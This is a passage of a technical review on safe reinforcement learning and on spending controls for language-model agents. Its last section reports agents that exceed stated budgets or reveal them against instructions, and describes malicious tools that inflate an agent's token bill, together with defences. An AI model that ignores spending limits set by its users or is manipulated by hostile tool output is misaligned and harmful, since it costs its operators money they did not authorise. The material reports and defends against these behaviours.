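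*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that computes shields for random and adversarial environments. The library calculates each action's risk, which is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is at most a chosen threshold. If no action meets the threshold, it allows only the least risky ones.

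In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10 per cent chance of slipping. Pranger and Könighofer trained it five times in each setting. With shield thresholds of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, the agent earned high rewards early and rarely fell in, whereas without a shield it fell in throughout training. In another test, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The opponent followed a fixed route, but the shield's model allowed it to move in the worst possible way, and the threshold was zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the opponent, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught and earned little reward.

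A threshold above zero limits the risk of each action, but not the risk of a whole run. An agent that takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of an immediate violation, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation. The protection depends on how often the agent takes the risks the shield allows. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares shields on three kinds of agent: one that pursues reward without regard to safety, one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acts at random. With a threshold of zero, risk doesn't accumulate over a run, because a permitted action always leaves the agent with another action of zero risk.

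### Robust invariant sets

A vehicle's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so the elimination procedure can't check them one by one. For such systems, the counterpart of the winning region is the robust invariant set. It contains every state from which the agent has a policy that keeps the system within its limit despite any disturbances up to a stated size.

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall. Its brakes reduce its speed by 3 metres per second every second, but a tailwind can cancel up to 1 of those 3. In the worst case, a vehicle with speed v needs v²/4 metres to stop. Ten metres from the wall, it is safe at 6 metres per second, when it needs 9 metres to stop, but not at 7 metres per second, when it needs 12.25. Ignoring the wind would give a stopping distance of 8.2 metres at the higher speed and make the vehicle appear safe.

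Worst-case reachability analysis finds this set for systems that have no such simple formula. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, describe it in terms of a safety value. Let h(x) be the slack in state x, such as the distance to the wall, with negative values for violations. The safety value V(x) is the smallest slack that will ever occur if the agent does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

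V(x) = min { h(x), max over u of min over a of V(x′) }

where u is the agent's action, a is the disturbance and x′ is the next state. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 make up the robust invariant set. In the example, the safety value is 1 metre at a speed of 6 metres per second and −2.25 metres at a speed of 7.

Inside the set, the agent may pursue reward with any action that keeps it there whatever the disturbance. Outside the set, the worst disturbance will eventually cause a violation, so Li and colleagues have the agent ignore reward and maximise the safety value.

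An exact calculation is practical only for small systems. A grid with 100 points for each variable has 10,000 points for a position and a speed. It would have 10¹⁴ points for the seven variables of the simulated racing car that Li and colleagues use, and 10³⁴ for the 17 variables of their walking robot.

### Training against a learned adversary

For large systems, Li and colleagues estimate the safety value with a neural network and train four policies together. A safety policy chooses actions that raise the estimated safety value, while a safety adversary chooses disturbances that lower it. The agent acts using a third policy, the task policy, which is trained to earn reward while a performance adversary is trained to reduce that reward.

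A multiplier penalizes unsafe actions, as in the methods for budgets, but here its size depends on the state. Where the estimated safety value is negative, training raises the multiplier towards its maximum, so the task policy concentrates on safety.

Li and colleagues proved that an exact version of this procedure works for finite games in which the next state depends only on the two sides' moves. It finds the largest robust invariant set and the policy with the best worst-case reward inside it, up to a small approximation in the safety value. The set can only grow during the calculation. The proof doesn't apply to neural networks, whose estimates may be wrong.

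The experiments used a cart that balances a pole, the racing car and the walking robot, with five training runs for each. The disturbances could be up to half as strong as the agent's own control inputs for the cart and a quarter as strong for the car. Each agent was tested with no disturbance, with an attack on its safety and with an attack on its reward. Only the full method and a version without the performance adversary stayed within the limits in all three conditions. An ordinary multiplier method and a reachability method that ignores disturbances were safe only when there was no attack, and in that condition the full method earned more reward than either.

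The tests used only adversaries that the method itself had trained, so a stronger attacker might still succeed. A weak learned adversary makes the estimated safety value too high. In the wall example, if the adversary had only learned to produce winds half as strong as the maximum, the estimated stopping distance from 7 metres per second would be 9.8 metres. The agent would then accept that speed 10 metres from the wall, although it may need 12.25 metres to stop.

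The adaptive margin of Huriot and colleagues, from the previous section, can correct such estimates, but only after errors have occurred. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) tests a learned set before the agent relies on it. The method proposes a new safe set from some of the data, tests it on separate data, and adopts it as a shield only if it passes. For systems whose transition probabilities are linear in known features, this guarantees safety with high probability, though not with certainty.

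### What the check depends on

Even an exact calculation can give an unsafe answer if its model is wrong. If the other party in the large job can demand 4 units instead of 3, the agent needs a balance of 10, and a shield that requires 9 is unsafe. According to *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), much of the work on shielding assumes that the safety-relevant part of the environment is fully known. Alshiekh and colleagues consider some such model unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state, because without one the agent can't know which actions are allowed.

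Other researchers let the agent learn the model while it acts. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) does this for safety games. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield looks 100 steps ahead, uses pessimistic estimates of uncertain probabilities and updates on new data every 1,000 episodes. The benchmark is a shield that has the true model from the start. An agent still learning the model sometimes has to act before it knows what could follow, so it can't rule out early violations.

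The agent also has to know which state it is in. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves its results on shields for safety games with perfect information, in which the agent always knows the state. Suppose that recent charges of up to 2 units may be missing from the displayed balance. If the display shows 10, the true balance is between 8 and 10, and the agent has to decline the large job because the job would be unsafe at 8. It can accept only when the display shows at least 11.

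The number of states grows quickly as well. Ten robots with 20 positions each have about 10¹³ joint states. Even though the elimination looks at each move only once, that is too many to list. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) splits the work by giving each agent its own shield. Each shield can rely on the other agents to keep their guarantees, so the method suits a team better than a group of rivals.

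Pranger and Könighofer's library lists every state separately, so it handles only small models. Users can shrink a model by leaving out details that don't affect safety or by merging similar states. But a merged state must include everything that could happen in any of the original states, so the shield may block safe actions.

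## Reinforcement learning under constraints in an unknown environment

An agent can compute a shield only if it has a model of what could happen. Without a model, it has to learn how its actions affect reward and the constraints by trying them, and some of those actions may violate the constraints. Common training methods often produce a policy that roughly satisfies the constraints on average by the end of training. Satisfying them during training as well is harder and requires some initial knowledge of what is safe.

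### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step of an episode, the agent observes the state s and takes an action a, which brings a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent wants a policy that solves

maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ

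where the sums run over one episode and ξ is the cost limit.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route, which earns a reward of 6 units at no cost, or a short route through a hall. Half the time the hall is clear, and the robot earns 10. Otherwise the hall is crowded, and the robot can either wait, which earns 4, or push through, which earns 10 but causes bumps with a cost of 4 units. The expected cost per trip must be at most 1 unit.

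If the robot always takes the short route and waits whenever there is a crowd, it earns 7 on average at no cost. If it always pushes through, it earns 10 at an expected cost of 2. The best policy takes the short route and pushes through half of the crowds, which earns 8.5 at an expected cost of exactly 1. A robot that knew these numbers could find this policy by linear programming, because expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action.

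### Training for an average limit

In practice the agent doesn't know the environment's parameters, and most methods train a neural network by trial and error. Lagrangian methods apply the multiplier method to this problem, adjusting the multiplier λ according to the average cost of recent episodes. PPO-Lagrangian combines this rule with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small.

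In the robot example, pushing through a crowd earns 6 units more than waiting but incurs a penalty of 4λ. A robot that always takes the better option pushes through every crowd when λ is below 1.5 and always waits when λ is above 1.5. As λ moves back and forth around 1.5, the robot can meet the cost limit on average over many episodes. But if training stops at an arbitrary moment, the final policy may have twice the permitted cost.

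Other methods control cost through the policy updates themselves. FOCOPS looks for a policy with higher reward and an acceptable estimated cost, but only among policies close to the current one, because data from the current policy are of little use for evaluating very different ones. CRPO increases reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces cost when it isn't.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained each policy for 500 million steps, usually with ten runs per method and task, and called a policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25.

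| Method | How it treats cost | Share of the 24 tasks where it was safe | Tasks where it earned the most among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | fixed price | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjustable price | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | adjustable price with damping | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | penalty that grows after violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | limited policy steps | 83% | 6 |
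| CRPO | alternates between reward and cost | 58% | 3 |
| PPO-Sauté | shows the policy its remaining budget | 25% | 1 |

PPO-Lagrangian was safe most often but rarely earned the highest reward. The cost limit was also easy to meet on some tasks. At the lowest difficulty, PPO met it on two of the eight tasks even though it ignores costs.

An adjustable penalty tends to bring the average cost close to the limit, not safely below it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian's final average costs on six tasks with a limit of 20 ranged from 18.5 to 20.8, exceeding the limit on two tasks. A limit of zero leaves no room for such errors. Only some of the standard methods tested in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) met this limit. The paper's new method had an average cost of at most 0.03 on each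 of 11 tasks.

### Bad episodes behind a good average

A policy that meets the limit on average can still have episodes with very high costs. The delivery robot's best policy incurs no cost on three trips out of four and a cost of 4 units on the fourth, so the average cost in its worst 10 per cent of trips is four times the limit.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured this tail for five standard methods on three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The average cost in the worst 10 per cent of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. On the one task where they tested all five methods, four exceeded the limit even on average, with costs of 47 to 55. The fifth averaged 19 but earned only 2.9 units of reward, compared with about 25 for the three best methods, and its worst 10 per cent of episodes still cost 139 on average. These figures aren't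 directly comparable with those of Tomilin and colleagues, who made their navigation tasks harder and trained on a different simulator.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on the same task, including penalties based on the tail itself. As the penalties grew, reward fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes stayed above about 130. Results were better for simulated running robots with a speed limit. On the two running tasks that started with the worst tails, several methods brought the tail within the limit without losing much reward. Even an ordinary Lagrangian method succeeded when its internal limit was lower than the real one.

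They argue that an agent can control the tail only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A running robot can do this by staying just below the speed limit, but in the navigation tasks, safe episodes either earned little or were too rare.

### Violations during training

A test of the final policy also leaves out violations during training. In one task used by Tomilin and colleagues, a humanoid robot had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods they tracked met the cost limit at the end, but three had exceeded it during training. The fourth, FOCOPS, barely learned the task. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight easiest tasks, but it also had the most violations on all but one. On the humanoid task, its excess cost, averaged over training, was larger than the limit.

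Constraint violations during training are harmless in a simulator. But if a robot learns on a real factory floor, they matter as much as violations by its final policy.

### Why an agent can't learn safely from nothing

Suppose an agent can run a machine normally, which earns 0.5 units per round, or pull a lever it has never tried. In environment A, pulling the lever earns 1 unit per round and does no harm. In environment B, the first pull destroys the machine. The agent cannot find out which environment it is in without pulling the lever.

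The agent's probability of ever pulling the lever is therefore the same in both environments. If it must keep the machine intact in B with a probability of at least 99 per cent, it can pull the lever in A with a probability of at most 1 per cent. Over 1,000 rounds in A, its expected regret is at least 0.99 × 500 = 495 units. More rounds don't help, because an agent that doesn't pull the lever never gets any new information.

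*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) proves a general version of this argument. Suppose an agent knows that a set of actions is safe, but no measurements of these actions could prove that any other action is safe. If every action in the set gives at least k less reward per round than the best safe action, then any agent that always stays safe has a regret of at least kT over T rounds.

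The agent with the lever already knows one safe policy, which is to run the machine normally. This isn't enough, because a single mistake is irreversible and the agent may not take even a small risk of one. It would also need evidence about the lever that it could gather safely, such as from a test on a spare machine.

The positive results below simplify the problem by assuming that every episode starts afresh, that its cost can't exceed a known maximum, and that the limit applies to the expected cost. Under these assumptions, a known policy that stays below the limit leaves slack that the agent can use for experiments. This approach is unsuitable for irreversible damage, because even a small risk per episode adds up over many episodes.

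### Mixing a safe policy with a learned one

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agent can use this slack even when an adversary chooses the rewards of each episode. Costs and state transitions follow fixed distributions that the agent doesn't know. It sees only the rewards and costs of the steps it takes. At the start, it knows one policy that stays strictly below the limit, along with that policy's expected cost c₀.

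In each episode, their algorithm S-OPS works as follows:

1. From the data so far, it determines which policies might meet the limit if their uncertain costs turn out to be low.
2. It chooses one of these policies with a method related to Hedge.
3. It calculates w, the highest expected cost that this new policy could plausibly have.
4. If w is above the limit ξ, the agent tosses a weighted coin before the episode. It follows the known safe policy with probability p and the new policy otherwise, where

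p = (w − ξ) / (w − c₀)

The expected cost of the episode is then at most p · c₀ + (1 − p) · w, which equals ξ. Step 1 is optimistic about uncertainty, which keeps every truly safe policy available, including the best one, so the agent can still learn to match it. Step 3 is pessimistic to keep the expected cost within the limit.

Suppose the limit is 5 and no episode can cost more than 10. The table shows how often the agent has to use the known safe policy:

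| Highest plausible cost of the new policy | Known policy costs 3 | Known policy costs 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no data yet) | 71% | 98% |
| 6 | 33% | 91% |
| 5.5 | 20% | 83% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

The agent can experiment in 29 per cent of episodes from the start if its known policy has a cost of 3, but in only 2 per cent if the cost is 4.9, so it learns much more slowly with the higher-cost policy.

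Stradi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and regret is sublinear. But this expectation averages over the coin toss, and in the first row of the table, the agent sometimes follows a new policy that could cost 10. The method also needs costs to come from a fixed distribution. If an adversary chose them, the agent couldn't use past data to bound the new policy's next cost, so it could never safely use the known policy less often than in the first row.

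### The price of a small margin

Let m₀ be the margin of the known policy, ξ − c₀. The formula for p implies

p · m₀ = (1 − p) · (w − ξ)

so p is at most (w − ξ)/m₀. The excess w − ξ comes from uncertainty about the new policy, which shrinks as data accumulate. Over T episodes, these excesses, weighted by how often the agent uses the new policy, add up to order √T. Dividing by m₀ shows that using the safe policy adds regret of order √T/m₀. The original analysis gave a bound of order √T/m₀² for margins below 1. Zuo and Stradi obtained the better bound by including these weights.

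Some unknown policy may have a much larger margin than the known one. The largest available margin is m, the feasibility margin. Zuo and Stradi therefore designed MA-OPS, which first looks for a safer policy and then uses it as the safe policy in S-OPS. During the search, it mixes each candidate with the original safe policy by the same formula, so the search also stays within the limit. It stops when it has a policy whose margin is provably at least half of an optimistic estimate of m. The regret is then of order

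√T/m + 1/(m₀m)

up to logarithmic factors and factors for the size of the problem. For example, let T be a million, m₀ be 0.01 and m be 0.5. Leaving out those factors, the original bound for S-OPS is 10 million units, the improved bound is 100,000, and the bound for MA-OPS is 2,200. The small initial margin now affects only the cost of the search, which doesn't grow with T.

Zuo and Stradi also proved that no algorithm that stays safe in every episode can do better, except by the omitted factors. Both parts of the proof use environments that the agent can't easily tell apart.

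For the term √T/m, suppose the most rewarding action has a cost exactly at the limit in one environment and 1/√T above it in another. With 10,000 episodes, the difference is 0.01, too small to detect reliably. If a safer action has a margin of 0.1, the agent has to use it about 9 per cent of the time to be safe in the second environment. Because the agent can't reliably tell the two environments apart, it does the same in the first and gives up reward unnecessarily in about 900 episodes.

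The term 1/(m₀m) comes from a milder version of the lever problem. Two actions earn high rewards. One is well within the limit and the other exceeds it, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Until it finds out, it can use them in only a fraction of episodes, of order m₀/m. Each use provides information of order m², so the agent gains information of order m₀m per episode and needs about 1/(m₀m) episodes to tell the actions apart. With m₀ = 0.01 and m = 0.1, that is about 1,000 episodes.

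### Learning a limit on every action

The coin toss controls only an expected cost. Sridharan and Yoo study a stricter requirement: every action the agent takes must, with high probability, meet an unknown limit. The agent gets noisy measurements of how close each action comes to the limit, while an adversary chooses the losses. After each round, the agent learns the loss that every action would have incurred.

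Suppose the agent sets the load on a machine, and each unit of load raises the temperature by an unknown amount of at most 1 degree. The total rise must not exceed 1 degree, so a load of 1 is certainly safe. After several noisy measurements at that load, the agent can tell that each unit adds between 0.2 and 0.3 degrees. Loads up to 3.3 are now certainly safe, and loads up to 5 may be. An ordinary learning algorithm recommends a load from the larger range, such as 5, and the agent scales it down to 3.3. The temperature rise at a heavier load is larger and easier to distinguish from noise, so the two limits move closer together.

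For linear losses and limits like this one, the regret over T rounds is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with T^(2/3) for the best earlier algorithm. Over a million rounds, the regret is 1,000 units instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method works because the agent can learn the effect of heavier loads from light ones. If it initially knew only that a load of zero was safe, it would learn nothing, because zero load doesn't raise the temperature, whatever the unknown amount is.

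If the agent only has to keep the total violation sublinear, it can follow the recommendations without scaling them down. It then learns about the limit by sometimes exceeding it.

### Starting without a known safe policy

An agent that knows no safe policy can't guarantee that its first episodes are safe. Stradi and colleagues give another algorithm that achieves regret of order √T if the agent accepts a total violation of order √T. The agent doesn't need to know the margin, which can even be zero. They also prove that an agent whose total violation is of smaller order must have regret of at least order √T/m in the worst case. If a policy with a positive margin exists, the agent can limit its total violation to an amount that doesn't grow with T by first finding a safe policy.

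The search uses two learning algorithms. One chooses policies that reduce a weighted sum of the costs, and the other puts more weight on whichever constraint the agent is meeting least well. Because both have sublinear regret, the average slack eventually becomes positive on every constraint. The search stops when this slack is too large to be due to chance. Picking one of the earlier policies at random at the start of each episode is then a strictly safe policy, and the agent uses it as the known policy in S-OPS.

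*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to agents with several goals, such as speed and low energy use. It also covers an agent that knows a safe policy but not its cost. The agent repeats this policy, without causing violations, until the measured cost is clearly below the limit.

How long this takes depends heavily on what the agent knows. Suppose an episode has 10 steps that cost at most 1 each, with a limit on the total cost and a margin of 1. If the agent knows a safe policy, Li and colleagues' bound for measuring its cost is about 16,000 episodes, for a million episodes and 99 per cent confidence. If it has to find a safe policy among 20 states and 4 actions, the bound is of order 16 million episodes, before constants and logarithms. The agent may violate the limit throughout that search. The total violation doesn't grow with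 T, but the proven bound on it is very large. The actual search may be much shorter.

### An adversary who also acts

In all these results, the environment responds to the agent according to fixed probabilities. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, let an adversary influence the next state as well. Their example is a car merging into a busy lane, where another driver may block it or accelerate to close the gap. With y for the adversary's policy, the agent now has to solve

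maximise min over y of R(π, y) subject to max over y of C(π, y) ≤ ξ

where R and C are the expected reward and cost of an episode. The worst adversary for reward may not be the worst for cost. In the following example, each cell gives the car's reward and then its cost, and the cost limit is 5:

| | Other driver blocks | Other driver accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges boldly | 2, 0 | 8, 6 |
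| Car waits for a gap | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |

If the car merges boldly, a blocking driver reduces its reward the most, and an accelerating driver makes it exceed the limit. Waiting for a gap is better in the worst case because it guarantees a reward of 5 and stays within the limit.

A multiplier method with a single adversary can wrongly prefer bold merging to waiting. If it subtracts 1 for each unit of cost above the limit and adds 1 for each unit below, bold merging scores 2 + 5 = 7 against a blocking driver and 8 − 1 = 7 against an accelerating one, while waiting scores only 5 + 1 = 6. Against the blocking driver, bold merging's slack makes up for its low reward, and against the accelerating driver, its high reward makes up for the violation. Ganguly and colleagues point out that the usual proof that the multiplier method solves the original problem therefore fails.

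They solve this by giving no credit for staying under the limit and applying a large, fixed penalty for exceeding it. With a penalty of 30, bold merging scores 2 against a blocking driver and 8 − 30 = −22 against an accelerating one, so its worst score is well below the 5 for waiting. The method in the previous section that trains separate adversaries for safety and performance avoids the same problem in another way.

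The RHC-UCRL algorithm learns a model of how the state changes and tracks the model's uncertainty. In each episode, it chooses the agent's policy using the most favourable model that fits the data, but against the worst adversary. It then chooses the adversary's policy using the least favourable model, runs the two policies together and updates the model. The learner therefore controls both sides during training, which is possible in a simulator but not on a road where other drivers make their own decisions.

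If the model is easy enough to learn, regret and total violation are both sublinear with high probability. Episodes within the limit don't offset violations in the total, but the agent may still exceed the limit while it learns. The bounds grow exponentially with the number of steps per episode. If they double with each step, they grow by a factor of about 1,000 over 10 steps and about 10¹⁵ over 50.

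Ganguly and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small control tasks in which an adversary disturbed the motion. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the agent came close to the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed below its cost limit of 30. A version without the constraint earned slightly less and persistently exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes. In the task of keeping a pendulum upright, the constrained agent again stayed within its limit but earned less than the unconstrained one. The researchers set the penalty for violations by hand and didn't compare the algorithm with other constrained methods.

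## Spending limits for language-model agents

Training can't guarantee that an agent will stay within a limit, but if the limit is on spending, ordinary software can check each payment before it goes out. Language-model agents need such checks. In these agents, a language model repeatedly chooses the next step and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a payment service. The agents may buy goods for their users, and they also run up computing bills, because providers charge for every call to the model based on the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it reads and writes.

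### Why an instruction is not a limit

The simplest way to set a spending limit is to state it in the prompt. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with each other over cars, electronics and houses. The buyer's prompt gave a budget and told the agent to reject any deal above it. Buyers still agreed to deals over budget, at rates ranging from 0.36 per cent of cases with GPT-4o-mini to 11.76 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B. The best negotiator, o3, exceeded its budget in 2.73 per cent of cases. All the breaches occurred when the budget was below the retail price.

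These models are old, and newer ones may obey more often. But even at a breach rate of 0.36 per cent, an agent has a 50 per cent chance of at least one breach in about 190 negotiations, assuming the risk is the same and independent in each. An adversary can also look for situations where the model fails.

Stating a limit without enforcing it does little to control computing bills. In Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues' *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), coding agents repaired faulty programs. Agents told that each task had a budget of 1,532 tokens, which was not enforced, used an average of 9,281 tokens per run, about six times the budget. Agents with no stated budget used 10,088.

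The limit therefore has to be in software that the model can't change, just as a shield sits outside a learned policy. The agent must not be able to raise the limit, reset the count or pay by another route. In practice, the software holds the payment details and the access key for the model provider, and the agent has to request every payment and model call through it.

### Reserving money before each call

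A shop states its price in advance, but a model provider can't, because nobody knows how much text the model will write until it stops. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe token use as random and observable only after the fact. The software can still limit the length of the output and so work out the most a call can cost. For a cap of B, it proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates r, the highest possible cost of the call, from the length of the input, the output limit and the provider's prices.
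2. It adds r to the money already spent and the money reserved for other calls. If the sum is above B, it refuses the call. Otherwise it reserves r.
3. It makes the call.
4. It records the true cost, c.
5. It releases the rest of the reservation, r − c.

Suppose a provider charges 3 units per million input tokens and 15 units per million output tokens. A call with 20,000 input tokens and at most 4,000 output tokens can cost up to 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12 units. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens, the call costs 0.075 units and the software releases the remaining 0.045 units.

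Step 2 keeps the sum of spent and reserved money at or below B. Replacing a reservation r with the true cost c can't raise that sum as long as c is at most r, so the agent never spends more than B.

Reservations matter most when calls overlap. Suppose the cap is 100, the agent has spent 97, and it starts five calls at once that may cost up to 2 units each. Without reservations, each call passes the check because 97 + 2 is 99, and the total can reach 107. With reservations, the software sets aside 2 units for the first call and refuses the second because it could bring the total to 101. If the first call costs only 0.5 units, the software releases the other 1.5, and another call can start.

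The check and the reservation must form a single operation that no other call can interrupt. If all five calls read the total of 97 before any of them records its reservation, they all pass the check, and the total can again reach 107. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which lets only one call at a time check the total and record its reservation.

The same problem arises when an agent delegates work to other agents. Ye and Tan require the delegated budgets to total no more than the parent's budget. An agent with 100 units may give 40 to each of two helpers and keep 20, but it may not let both draw on the full 100. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested helpers that drew on one budget at the same time. They exceeded it in all 30 runs without a lock, but never with one. Khan also wrote a Rust library that prevents programmers from forgetting this protection, because the compiler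 rejects any program that copies a budget or uses one after handing it over. With a single agent, a four-line counter using the same cost estimates kept to the cap as well as the library did.

Some common safeguards add up costs but check the total only after each call, so they allow one call too many. Others limit the number of steps, regardless of how much each step costs. Khan compared reservations with five common safeguards, using an agent stuck in a loop of failed attempts and a cap of 2 cents. The agent exceeded the cap in every run with the five safeguards, and never with reservations. In a test with a cap of about half a cent, spending under a step limit reached 1,395 per cent of the cap.

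### What reservations cost and assume

A cautious estimate reserves money that the agent may not need. Khan's standard estimate reserves four to six times the true cost. If calls cost 1 unit each but the software reserves 5, an agent with a budget of 100 must stop with 4 units unspent and can run at most 20 calls at once. An adaptive version reserves about twice the true cost in the median case. Counting tokens with the provider's tool makes the estimate almost exact but adds roughly 1 to 2 seconds to each call.

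The guarantee also requires the provider to respect the output limit, report usage truthfully and keep its prices unchanged during the run. If a call fails, it may be unclear whether the provider will charge for it, so Khan's library counts the whole reservation as spent.

Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee. These models write hidden intermediate text before they answer. Providers charge for this text, and according to Khan the output limit doesn't bound it. Initial estimates of its cost have been wrong by a factor of ten. If an agent has spent 97 units and reserves 2 for a call that then costs 20, it ends at 117. For such models, Khan recommends using the provider's limits on reasoning as the main control and reservations as a backup.

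### A catalogue of overruns

Ye and Tan describe a four-agent research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days in late 2025. The team running it had set no budget and learned of the problem from a $47,000 bill. All eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan reviewed could limit the number of iterations, but none offered a cost budget as part of a formal contract for the agent.

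In June 2026, Khan published a catalogue of 63 confirmed overruns from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. The evidence comes from public reports on the software site GitHub. The largest single loss in the catalogue was about $2,150. In another case, a user of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code spent $235 in four days. The catalogue also includes 47 related entries, such as requests for a budget feature that didn't exist. Khan sorted all 110 by cause:

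| Main cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts at a failing step | 27 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 |
| Growing amounts of text sent with each call | 13 |
| Growing amounts of stored data | 13 |
| No means of setting a budget | 12 |
| Work passed on to many other agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media that used many tokens | 6 |

The exact numbers deserve little weight, because two people who assigned the causes independently agreed only moderately. The catalogue also can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for reports of failures in popular projects. To check whether the search had created the pattern, Khan looked at 20 projects chosen by popularity alone and found similar reports in 12, although only one person classified those.

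A working spending cap limits the loss from all eight causes but removes hardly any of them. An agent that keeps repeating a failing step still spends its whole budget and finishes nothing. Khan's library directly fixes only the 12 cases where no budget could be set. It is written in Rust, which none of the projects in the catalogue use, so it would have to be rewritten for them. It also works only within one running program, so agents spread over several machines need a shared service to track their total spending.

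### Should an agent know its budget?

An agent that knows its budget might plan better, so a company that enforces a cap must decide whether to mention it in the prompt. Nabi and colleagues tested this with a placebo, an unrelated sentence of similar length saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. The main test used 136 short programs with errors and ran each one four times per condition. The cap allowed about two repair attempts.

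| Sentence added to the prompt | Cap enforced | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| budget | no | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| none | yes | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| unrelated | yes | 60.7% | 992 |
| budget | yes | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing the cap without any added sentence lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per solved task by a factor of about 12. On a smaller set of programs, agents solved more tasks when the cap was larger, from 63 per cent with a cap for one attempt to 71 per cent with a cap for two and 82 per cent with a cap for four.

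The budget sentence raised the success rate by 4.4 points, but the placebo, an unrelated sentence, raised it by 7.2 points. The budget sentence did 2.8 points worse than the placebo, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 points better. With a tighter cap, it did 4.2 points worse. Without the placebo, the experiment would have suggested that agents benefit from knowing their budget. Showing the agent its remaining budget after every attempt didn't help either.

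The result may not extend to stronger agents. The main test used one open model of moderate size, and the tasks required little planning. An agent with hours of work ahead of it could use the information to decide what to skip. The unrelated sentence may also have helped because it mentioned an evaluation. Nabi and colleagues tested only one wording, so they couldn't rule this out.

### Attacks that inflate the bill

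An agent usually sends the whole history of its task with every call, so its operator pays for the same text repeatedly. If the agent starts with 1,000 tokens and receives another 500 from a tool after each call, the operator pays for 32,500 input tokens over 10 calls and about 2.6 million over 100. This growth is normal in long tasks, but a malicious tool can exploit it by lengthening the history or prolonging the task, and the attacker doesn't need access to the operator's account.

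In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured such attacks on six model families. In the worst session, the agent read 14,293 times as many tokens in total as in its first call. Attacked sessions cost up to $3.40, while no normal session cost more than 2.5 cents.

A cap on total spending limits the loss, but an attacker can still use up the budget before the agent finishes its task. Zhang and colleagues therefore also limit the size and growth of each input and the number of repeated calls. The software applies these checks before a tool's output goes back to the model. In replays, the checks contained all 41 recorded attacks under each of three settings, but these attacks couldn't adapt to the defence as a live attacker might.

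The defence must also leave the agent enough history to do its work. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents solved only 2 when the software deleted old tool outputs, but 10 or 11, depending on the provider, when it compressed them. A fixed cap can also stop legitimate work. Agents completed 13 of 24 workflows under a fixed cap of 10 cents, and 22 when the software allowed further spending as long as the task was making progress. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of software that connects agents to tools, and found a visible safeguard of this kind in only 71.

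### Agents that buy from other agents

In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a simple check on the price would have stopped every purchase over budget, but not the other losses they found. Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price. Often, the seller had asked for the budget, the buyer had revealed it despite being prompted not to unless necessary, and the seller had then raised its price towards that figure.

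Buyers also bargained less when they could afford to pay more. The average discount differed by almost 9 percentage points between the budgets that led to the largest and smallest discounts. A user could therefore give the agent a target below the cap that the software enforces. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this, and in their experiments low budgets also led to more breaches and more negotiations that dragged on without a result.

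An agent's quality also affects the price it negotiates. With DeepSeek-R1 as the seller, weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 did as the buyer. When the seller was the weaker agent, it received 7 to 14 per cent less. All of these losses can occur without exceeding a budget.

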